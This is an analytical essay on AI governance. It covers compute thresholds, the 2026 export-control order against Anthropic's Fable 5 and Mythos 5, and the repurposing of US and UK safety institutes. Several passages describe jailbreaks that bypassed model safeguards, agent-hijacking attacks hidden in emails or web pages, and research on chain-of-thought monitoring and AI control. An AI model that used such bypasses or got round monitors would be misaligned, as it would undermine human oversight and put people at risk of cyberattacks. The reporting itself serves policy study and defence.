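Much of the criticism applies less to a threshold used only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommended. A first filter should be set low, because a later test will clear the harmless models it catches, but nobody will run that test on a dangerous model it misses. The EU's threshold fits this description fairly well, since a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its compute, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

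SB 53 follows its compute test with a revenue test, which doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. According to *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, the expert report that Bommasani and colleagues wrote before the law recommended choosing which models to cover by their capabilities, uses and behaviour under adversarial testing. Under that approach, a small model that helped people write malware would receive scrutiny, while a large one that only analysed business data might not.

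That approach also has a drawback, because a developer cannot know the results of such tests before training begins, though it does know roughly how much compute it is about to buy. Outsiders can also check compute more easily than capability, at least if they can see the chips.

The dispute over where to set the compute threshold has reached Congress. In October 2026 David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, attacked a draft federal bill that would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had drafted the bill and that Sacks expected it to cover far smaller start-ups. On 30 November Sacks added that the costs could give better-funded laboratories an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) also reports his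 estimate that leading models are at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

Kaplan's figures, published four days later, weaken that comparison. If models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26 operations, a threshold of 10^25 is not a hundred times too low. Sacks's worry about start-ups does not depend on the comparison, because many companies can afford 10^25 operations at today's prices, and more will each year. The suspicion of capture is harder to assess. Anthropic did try to shape the rule, which is part of the evidence Carpenter and Moss would ask for. But the bill is not law, and a company that knows its own best models fall below 10^26 might propose 10^25 in good faith. Adding a revenue test to the 10^25 threshold would protect most start-ups.

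### The record on updating

Almost everyone who defends compute thresholds says that governments must update them. American officials have sometimes done this quickly. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia responded with slightly weaker versions that met the limits. A year later, as *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts, the department restricted those chips too, in a rule that took effect within a week. An agency that can change its own rules can move this quickly, at least when it sees a national security problem.

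California lawmakers made the compute threshold harder to change with each version of their AI legislation. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, according to the California Legislature's text. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general change the definition of a large developer by rule, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and the legislature must pass another bill to make them. This prevents a hostile official from raising the threshold until the law covers nobody, but it also makes the threshold more likely to become outdated, because no official can adjust it as the technology changes.

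A single compute threshold can't for long both track the frontier and cover every model above a fixed level of danger. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) finds that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. But the yearly review has the narrower task of keeping the definition on models "at the frontier". If the best models of 2028 take 10^28 operations to train, the department could reasonably recommend raising the threshold, even though models trained with 10^25 might by then have the capabilities that worried legislators in 2025.

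New York's legislators revisited their law in March 2026 but did not change its compute threshold. The European Commission can amend the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations without new legislation, and the Act lists improvements in algorithms as a reason to do so.

In November 2026 California officials proposed a way to rely less on the compute threshold. The recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) include baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout a model's development. The Department of Technology must complete its first review of the definitions by 1 January 2027. The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria all favour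 keeping some kind of compute threshold. The department must also follow any federal definition that is consistent with the Act's purposes, so if Congress adopted 10^25, it would have good reason to recommend the same figure.

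## The export-control order against two Claude models

In May 2025 the Commerce Department gave up enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule and its licence requirement for exporting model weights. On 12 June 2026 the department imposed a much broader requirement, ordering Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its two newest Claude models. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

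### From launch to restoration

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding software vulnerabilities to be safe for general release, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Only selected organisations could use it, through a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 had safeguards against hacking and sensitive questions about biology. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it.

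Before the launch, testers from the American government, the British institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that none of them had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks. The company had warned at launch that no developer could yet prevent every narrower jailbreak.

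Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, then found a way to prompt Fable that bypassed its safeguards. Fable identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrated how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

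At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing a licence requirement, effective immediately. The requirement applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* describes the penalty for disobeying.

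Lutnick had used an is-informed letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a given export. The department can send one without publishing it or seeking comments first. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), officials had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before they issued a public rule. The public saw the Anthropic letter's text only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

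Lutnick partly relented on 26 June with a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable remained under export control until the department lifted the order on 30 June, and users regained access on 1 July. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic and officials were still discussing which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

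### What testing came before the restoration

During those two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers, to catch the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stops the technique in that report over 99 percent of the time. When it blocks a request, an older model answers instead. With the new classifier, harmless coding requests are also blocked more often than before.

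Researchers at CAISI, the government testing centre that began as the US AI Safety Institute, tested Fable's safeguards with and without this addition. Anthropic said the researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", but gave no figures from CAISI and did not describe the tests. Because Anthropic's summary also covers the old safeguards, which were in place on 12 June, the urgency of the order is harder to understand. Very strong safeguards can still have a flaw, which Anthropic had never denied.

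The partial exemption for Mythos 5 seems to have depended on a different check, mostly of who would receive the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the model would reach people not supposed to have it. A check on recipients would explain why the version with fewer safeguards came back first.

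### Sacks's account and Anthropic's

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and still co-chair of a council of presidential science advisers, gave the administration's side in a post on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way around the barrier between Fable and the hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the administration "reluctantly" imposed the controls after he refused. Sacks accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety and denied that the order had anything to do with its earlier disputes with the government.

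On the day of the order, Anthropic wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It later tried the examples in Amazon's report on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's one demonstration. Anthropic argued that recalling models over findings like this would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

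The two accounts disagree more about how serious the flaw was than about what happened. An official also told Axios that the administration had sought a pause and failed to get one (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Anthropic may well have refused to withdraw Fable because it thought the flaw was trivial.

Anthropic has the more specific evidence on how serious the problem was. It named the models it had compared, and someone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. But the comparison doesn't fully answer the officials' worry, which was about the capabilities behind the safeguards. Someone who gets past GPT-5.5's safeguards still has only GPT-5.5, but a broader way around Fable's would give them something close to Mythos. Officials had one demonstration and a few days to consider it, so they could not be sure how much of Fable's safeguards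 could be bypassed.

The administration also did not have a single explanation. Sacks wanted the controls lifted once Anthropic fixed the flaw. The official who spoke to Axios expected the model to stay locked until the government strengthened its own systems. A source told Semafor that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos, but an Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not mentioned this in their talks about the jailbreak. Sacks's version best fits the outcome, because the controls ended after Anthropic built a new filter.

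### The two provisions in the letter

One of the two legal provisions Lutnick cited was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The same section sets requirements for consulting other agencies and notifying the public. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether the department had met those requirements.

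Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to approve is-informed letters (S&P Global, 2026). His explanation describes the bureau's usual practice but does not settle whether an interim control under the 2018 Act requires more involvement from other agencies.

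The other provision, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, allows the bureau to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick's order, however, covered foreign nationals of every country. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave the department some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds. The department could defend the wider scope by pointing out that a Chinese intelligence officer can easily open an account from another country, but an order based on nationality does not prevent the same officer from borrowing an American's account.

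### Whether using a model exports it

Both provisions apply only if someone exports a controlled item. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use other goods, software or technology. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify anything whose development, production or use required Fable or Mythos. The department had also never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

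Unlike an ordinary export, a deemed export can take place entirely inside the country. If a company in Ohio gives controlled designs to a Chinese engineer working in its office, the law treats this as an export to China. The regulation requires a "release" of technology or source code to the foreign person. So for foreign nationals in the United States, the legality of the order depends on whether Anthropic releases Fable's technology to them when they type a question and read the reply.

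Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such access is probably not an export, because users never see the model's weights, design or source code. When the bureau revised its rules in 2016, it explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The bureau had also issued three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as not an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. Cloud companies had relied on these opinions for years, and the bureau still had them on its website in June 2026.

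The department's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could copy much of Fable's ability without obtaining the weights, by training its own model on Fable's answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of extracting Claude's abilities by asking it large numbers of questions. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable form of an ordinary program. Engineers can reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of work, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison doesn't fully hold, because a country worried about cyberattacks cares about the copied ability and not the original code, but that is mainly a reason to change the regulation.

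Before Lutnick's letter became public, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, showed how much depends on what exactly the department controls:

| Object of the control | Who would be affected | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with them | Customers never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Users who might receive them | Lutnick did not specify any |
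| Any use of the model | All foreign users and employees | The bureau's guidance on remote software points the other way |

Lutnick chose the broadest control, which is also the hardest to defend. A control on dangerous answers avoids the problem of release, because a user who reads an answer has received it. Instructions for a cyberattack might also count as technology themselves. But to justify a ban on all use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers, and this was the fact in dispute. Rozenshtein still found the legal framework plausible on its face, unlike the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. Harvard Law Review called the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain".

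Anthropic could also have argued that the regulations exempt software that is already widely available. This defence would have been awkward to combine with the argument about release, because it is hard to say that Anthropic has distributed a model widely if customers never receive it. The government would have had trouble switching to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, because Congress has barred presidents from using it to restrict "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

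### The pending bill and the abandoned lawsuit

Congress was already considering whether to extend export controls to remote use. On 12 January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items as well as exports, according to CM Trade Law (2026). Its supporters were mainly worried about Chinese companies using the cloud to rent advanced chips they were not allowed to buy. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026). In late June, two weeks after Lutnick had acted as if he already had that power, supporters were still urging Congress to pass the bill.

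Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that legislators thought the bureau lacked this authority. The argument is good but not decisive. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Sen. McCormick, 2025) criticizes the 2018 Act because it "does not explicitly address" remote access, which leaves room to argue that it does so implicitly. Congress also sometimes passes a law to confirm a disputed power. The bureau's own opinions are probably stronger evidence against the order than the bill.

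The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable, sued in Washington on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access. Legion argued that the order went beyond the 2018 Act and restricted informational materials, but it dropped the case after Anthropic restored the model. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, had wanted a ruling on whether an agency "can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning" (quoted in Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). No judge ruled on this, so the department can use the same theory again without having defended it in court.

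### What earlier safety work contributed

The order only resembles the Diffusion Rule, which also applied export controls to AI models. Lutnick relied on other provisions, and a control on weights would not have affected ordinary customers even if the department had been enforcing it. The rule may have made it more natural for officials to think of a model as an export, but they already had the 2018 Act and were sending is-informed letters about chips.

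The evidence is better for Anthropic's own warnings. In April the company had publicly described a Mythos model as too dangerous for general release. Sacks used this against Anthropic, writing that it had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon and that a bypass leading to a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. His statement counts as citing the warnings in support of the order, although he had not signed the order and wrote the day after it. EFF, a digital-rights group that opposed the order, also thought Anthropic had contributed to public anxiety about its models.

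Officials would probably have heard about the jailbreak without those warnings, because Amazon reported it. They also had their own testers, who had examined Fable's safeguards before the launch. The warnings may have made a drastic response more likely, but it is difficult to call this a misuse. If Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic had said, officials were right to take seriously a possible way of reaching its abilities.

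Only days before the letter, Amodei had written in an essay that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. Nothing shows that Lutnick relied on the essay, so the grade is resemblance only. Sacks's remark about lobbying is the closest thing to evidence of a link, but his point was that Anthropic was being inconsistent. After the essay, Anthropic could hardly object to the government having such a power, and in its 12 June statement it objected instead to the lack of a transparent legal process.

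CAISI is the clearest case of direct use, at least at the end of the episode, when its researchers tested the safeguards before the department lifted the order. The government created the institute to do this kind of work. CAISI's role in the original decision is less certain. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that another part of the department, CAISI, was responsible for assessment. He also insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". Neither answer shows that CAISI had studied Amazon's findings by 12 June.

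The claim that the order worked against safety is also debatable. In February, Hegseth had wanted fewer restrictions on Claude, while Lutnick's stated purpose was to keep dangerous abilities away from hostile users. Security experts did complain in an open letter, which EFF cites, that the order took the best tools away from people who repair software. Rozenshtein observed that a ban on foreign employees could exclude researchers needed to fix the flaw. Both harms were real but fairly short-lived, and the stricter filter brought some benefit.

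### Who welcomed the order and who feared it

Hegseth was delighted, and wrote that each day gave more proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, according to Rozenshtein. His remark weakened Sacks's claim that the order had nothing to do with earlier disputes. The administration also reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. On 26 June, however, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Officials were therefore restricting access to OpenAI's model too, although only Anthropic had received a legal order.

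People who wanted stronger oversight of AI had mixed feelings about the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that the United States now had a licensing regime in practice and that one might be necessary. But it called this one "the worst version" because officials had acted after the release, on one company's report, with no agreed threshold for what was too dangerous. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order on AI that expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

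Some of Anthropic's usual opponents were just as alarmed by the order. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who disagree with the company's support for regulation, wrote in a post that the government should not hang "a Sword of Damocles over every lab's head" (quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*). They expected companies to delay new models for fear of a similar letter. EFF, which had fought export controls on encryption software in the 1990s, considered such controls uniquely open to abuse.

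Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the shutdown showed the danger of depending too heavily on certain models. The research firm Gartner called it the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, and expected more such cases. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* also quotes a White House spokesman as saying the administration was working with the industry to balance innovation and national security.

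At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to single companies. His colleague Ami Bera asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, as Trump's executive order invited developers to do. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not come forward.

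## Government safety institutes

CAISI, whose researchers tested Fable's safeguards before the Commerce Department lifted its order, was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then renamed it and changed some of its duties. It stayed inside NIST, the federal standards agency (NIST, 2025), and kept its testing methods and its contacts at AI companies. Mahoney and Thelen would call this repurposing. British ministers had renamed their institute four months earlier, apparently with less effect on what it studied.

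### What Lutnick dropped, kept and added

When Lutnick announced the change, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The criticism was odd because the institute had never regulated anyone. His new list also gave national security a larger place than the old mission had.

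Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) quotes the original mission from the department's announcements of November 2023 and February 2024. The centre's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the newer duties in nearly the same words that SSTI, an American innovation-policy organisation, reprinted in 2025.

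| Duty in 2023 and 2024 | Duty from June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models | Develop guidelines on security and help industry write voluntary standards | Kept, without the word "safety" |
| Evaluate models to find and reduce safety risks | Lead unclassified tests for national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable" ones such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons | Narrowed |
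| Test new models under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Kept |
| Develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content | None | Dropped |
| Give researchers testing environments for studying new risks and known harms | None | Dropped |
| None stated | Develop tests with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Made explicit |
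| None | Compare American and adversary systems, and track the use of foreign AI and the state of international competition | Added |
| None | Look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Added |
| None | Oppose unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology, and secure US dominance of international standards | Added |

Much of the technical work could continue under either list, but the word "demonstrable" favours risks that a tester can already show in a laboratory. Biden's executive order had named evasion of human control as one of three dangers that justified reporting, and Lutnick's list does not mention it.

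CAISI's duty to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" is the furthest from its original mission and gives it a conflict of interest. If CAISI published evidence of a serious flaw in an American model, European regulators could cite it to support rules that CAISI is supposed to oppose. There is no evidence that CAISI has withheld a result for this reason, but a testing body is more credible when it has no stake in what it finds.

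The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, probably because of an executive order of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page since updated, cites that order to explain why NASA is changing its vocabulary. This time the centre's duties stayed almost the same, with "SI" in place of "AI".

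### Old methods, new subjects

Before Lutnick's announcement, the institute had published work on testing for agent hijacking. In this attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page so that an AI agent reading it will, for example, send out the user's private data. NIST later described its tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as part of the same line of work.

The DeepSeek evaluation appeared on 30 September 2025 and compared the company's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow a hijacker's instructions. With a common jailbreak, it answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. NIST (2025) also reported that DeepSeek's models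 repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, and that their downloads had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini matched the best DeepSeek model's performance for 35 percent less.

In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from that November, CAISI again found that the best Chinese model lagged behind leading American ones. By 2026 it was expressing the gap in months. To do this, it borrowed a method from exam statistics that treats models as students and tasks as questions. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

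p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)),

where θ is the model's ability and δ the difficulty of the task. CAISI fits both to a large table of results, then rescales ability so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. A lead of 460 points multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

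CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied about two months. The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests. On a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96, but on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78. Developers can't train on a test they have never seen, and CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results. Its estimate is therefore probably better, although a different mix of private tests would give a different number.

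CAISI tested the safeguards as well as the ability of GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On ExploitBench, where models try to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 percent.

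GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused to build an exploit when CAISI set this as a technical task. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. However, none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 that August. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI found it to be the most capable open-weight model in cyber tasks, meaning the most capable among models whose trained weights anyone can download. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so it is useful that CAISI agrees about the model's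 cyber ability, though its assessment does not confirm their figures on safeguards.

### Safety science or trade policy

Supporters of the evaluations have often read them as news about a race. *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, presented the DeepSeek results as a sign that the United States was winning "for now". It is easy to read the reports this way because they measure the gap between two countries. The one on GLM-5.2 also gives Z.ai's revenue and its market value of $65 billion, neither of which indicates whether the model is safe. The 2025 test of political narratives covered only one government's propaganda.

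The comparisons of safeguards also favour American companies in a less obvious way. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might add to its commercial service. It tested the American models' safeguards with their developers' filters on, but measured their ability with those filters off. Each choice makes sense separately, because a test of ability should find the maximum and a test of safeguards should reflect what the public gets. But a reader who combines the two results will credit American companies with a product they don't sell, one as capable as the unfiltered version and as safe as the filtered one.

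CAISI's defence is that a criminal who downloads an open-weight model gets exactly the model CAISI tested. It also warned that users who run such a model themselves can remove its safeguards, whatever the tests show. Other testers have reached similar conclusions. According to Brookings, the security firm Enkrypt AI had reported before Lutnick's announcement that DeepSeek's R1 was more likely than comparable American models to produce malicious code and material on weapons. The British institute, AISI, also tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which it chose because they were candidates to lead open-weight models in cyber ability. If the strongest downloadable models are Chinese, an institute concerned about misuse will test them whatever its government thinks about trade.

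CAISI has also published results that a trade campaign would have left out. It found V4 Pro cheaper to run than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, by as much as 53 percent. It described GLM-5.2 as harder to hijack than other open-weight models, and it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests because scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. Politics has probably influenced which models CAISI reports on more than it has influenced the findings.

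### A replaced director and a halt to publication

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, and then replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Mitchell reports that the department changed its mind while Burns was still completing the hiring process, whereas Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that officials pushed him out after four days in the job.

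The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. Burns's past employment at Anthropic, which was by then fighting the Pentagon in court, may have counted against him, but this is a guess from the timing. Testing continued after Fall's appointment, and under him CAISI signed new agreements with American developers.

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the instruction as a pause while agencies carried out Trump's AI order of 2 June, which assigned classified testing to other parts of the government.

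Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter to two White House officials on 26 June. Budd (2026) agreed that the National Security Agency should be involved, but wanted CAISI to work alongside it and asked that officials, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He argued that published findings help other researchers and keep American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. Both CAISI reports he cited were about DeepSeek. His office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), presented the request as a way to keep America's competitive edge.

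NIST resumed publication on 17 July, just over five weeks after the newspaper's report, with its *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Six days later it published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with the British institute on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. The GLM-5.3 assessment followed in September. It is unclear whether officials had withdrawn their instruction or had only made an exception for foreign models.

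Since June 2025, every assessment of a particular model on NIST's list of CAISI publications has been of a Chinese model. American models appear in these reports as comparisons, which is how the public learned Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench. CAISI also tests American models privately, and developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to NIST (2026).

Confidentiality explains some of this. A company that lends the government an unreleased model expects discretion, while anyone may download GLM-5.2 and write about it. But the old institute still published results under similar agreements. In November 2024 it reported that publicly known jailbreaks had defeated the safeguards of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a month later it published its tests of OpenAI's o1. The difference in treatment began well before the halt of June 2026, so the halt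 cannot have caused it. The new duties are a more likely cause, although companies may also have become less willing to have such results published.

### The British institute

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The stated purpose of the new name, as quoted by Brookings, was to emphasise "strengthening protections against the risks AI poses to national security and crime". Observers could have expected the institute to stop studying whether people might lose control of AI, one of the subjects ministers assigned it in 2023.

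In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control and acting as their developers intend. The same month, institute researchers and others published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). The paper concerns the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which a person or another program can read for signs of bad intentions. It argued that this is a valuable but fragile way to oversee models, because changes in training could make the written reasoning less informative. The institute's staff also work on AI control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get around them.

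This research has little to do with crime or foreign rivals, so it is good evidence that safety research can continue after an institute drops "safety" from its name. These examples can't show how much of the institute's budget goes to such work, or which other projects ended after the name change.

The American centre has also continued some of the older work. In November 2026 it asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability people gain from using a model, which Karnofsky's ideal experiment on biological weapons would measure. The important difference between the two countries is that CAISI has a duty to oppose foreign regulation, while the British institute was given no such duty when it was renamed.

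### Why redirection was easy

The Commerce Department set up the American institute without a law from Congress, and Brookings still described it as a temporary arrangement in March 2025. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and several colleagues had tried to establish it in law through a spending bill the year before, but they failed. Lutnick could therefore change the institute's duties with a press release.

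A statute can prevent a president from changing an agency's duties alone. Trump could dismiss the vice-chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board in 2025, but Congress wrote the board's duties into law, so he could not give it the task of defending American aircraft makers against foreign regulators without Congress.

CAISI is even more dependent because it is part of the Commerce Department, which can replace its director within days. White House officials could reportedly stop its reports without a vote, a hearing or a published reason. The British institute is also part of a government department, so ministers could impose an equally large change, though they have so far chosen a smaller one.

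Voluntary access had a less direct effect. CAISI cannot require developers to provide models, and a company that dislikes a published result can decline to cooperate next time. Open-weight models are the exception, because CAISI can download them without permission. Even a director with no interest in trade would therefore find open-weight Chinese models the easiest to test and write about. Mahoney and Thelen expect repurposing when an institution has weak defenders and its officials have wide discretion, and both were true of the institute.

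### Whether the security mission saved the institute

Supporters of the 2025 change could argue that the alternative was closure. After revoking Biden's AI order, Trump directed officials to review, within 180 days, everything agencies had done under it. The institute was an obvious target because it had "safety" in its name and no statutory basis. Brookings responded by defending the institute as a source of American leadership, but called its name a misnomer that evoked "speculative fears" of runaway machines. After Lutnick's announcement, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, welcomed the survival of the "core mission under a new name".

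Budd's letter is some evidence for this view. Budd, a Republican senator, defended CAISI against a Republican White House and relied heavily on its work on DeepSeek. He might have been much less interested in a body that mainly published the faults of American models.

The argument is less convincing as a claim that the institute had to change this much to survive. MacKenzie credited its survival to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public, and Obernolte had wanted to make the institute permanent before it had a new mission. With that much support, it might have survived under a narrower change like the British one. Testing for cyberattacks and biological weapons was already a security mission, and the institute had been doing it since 2024. The duty to resist foreign regulation did not protect any laboratory, and the administration's diplomats and trade officials could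 do that work without CAISI.

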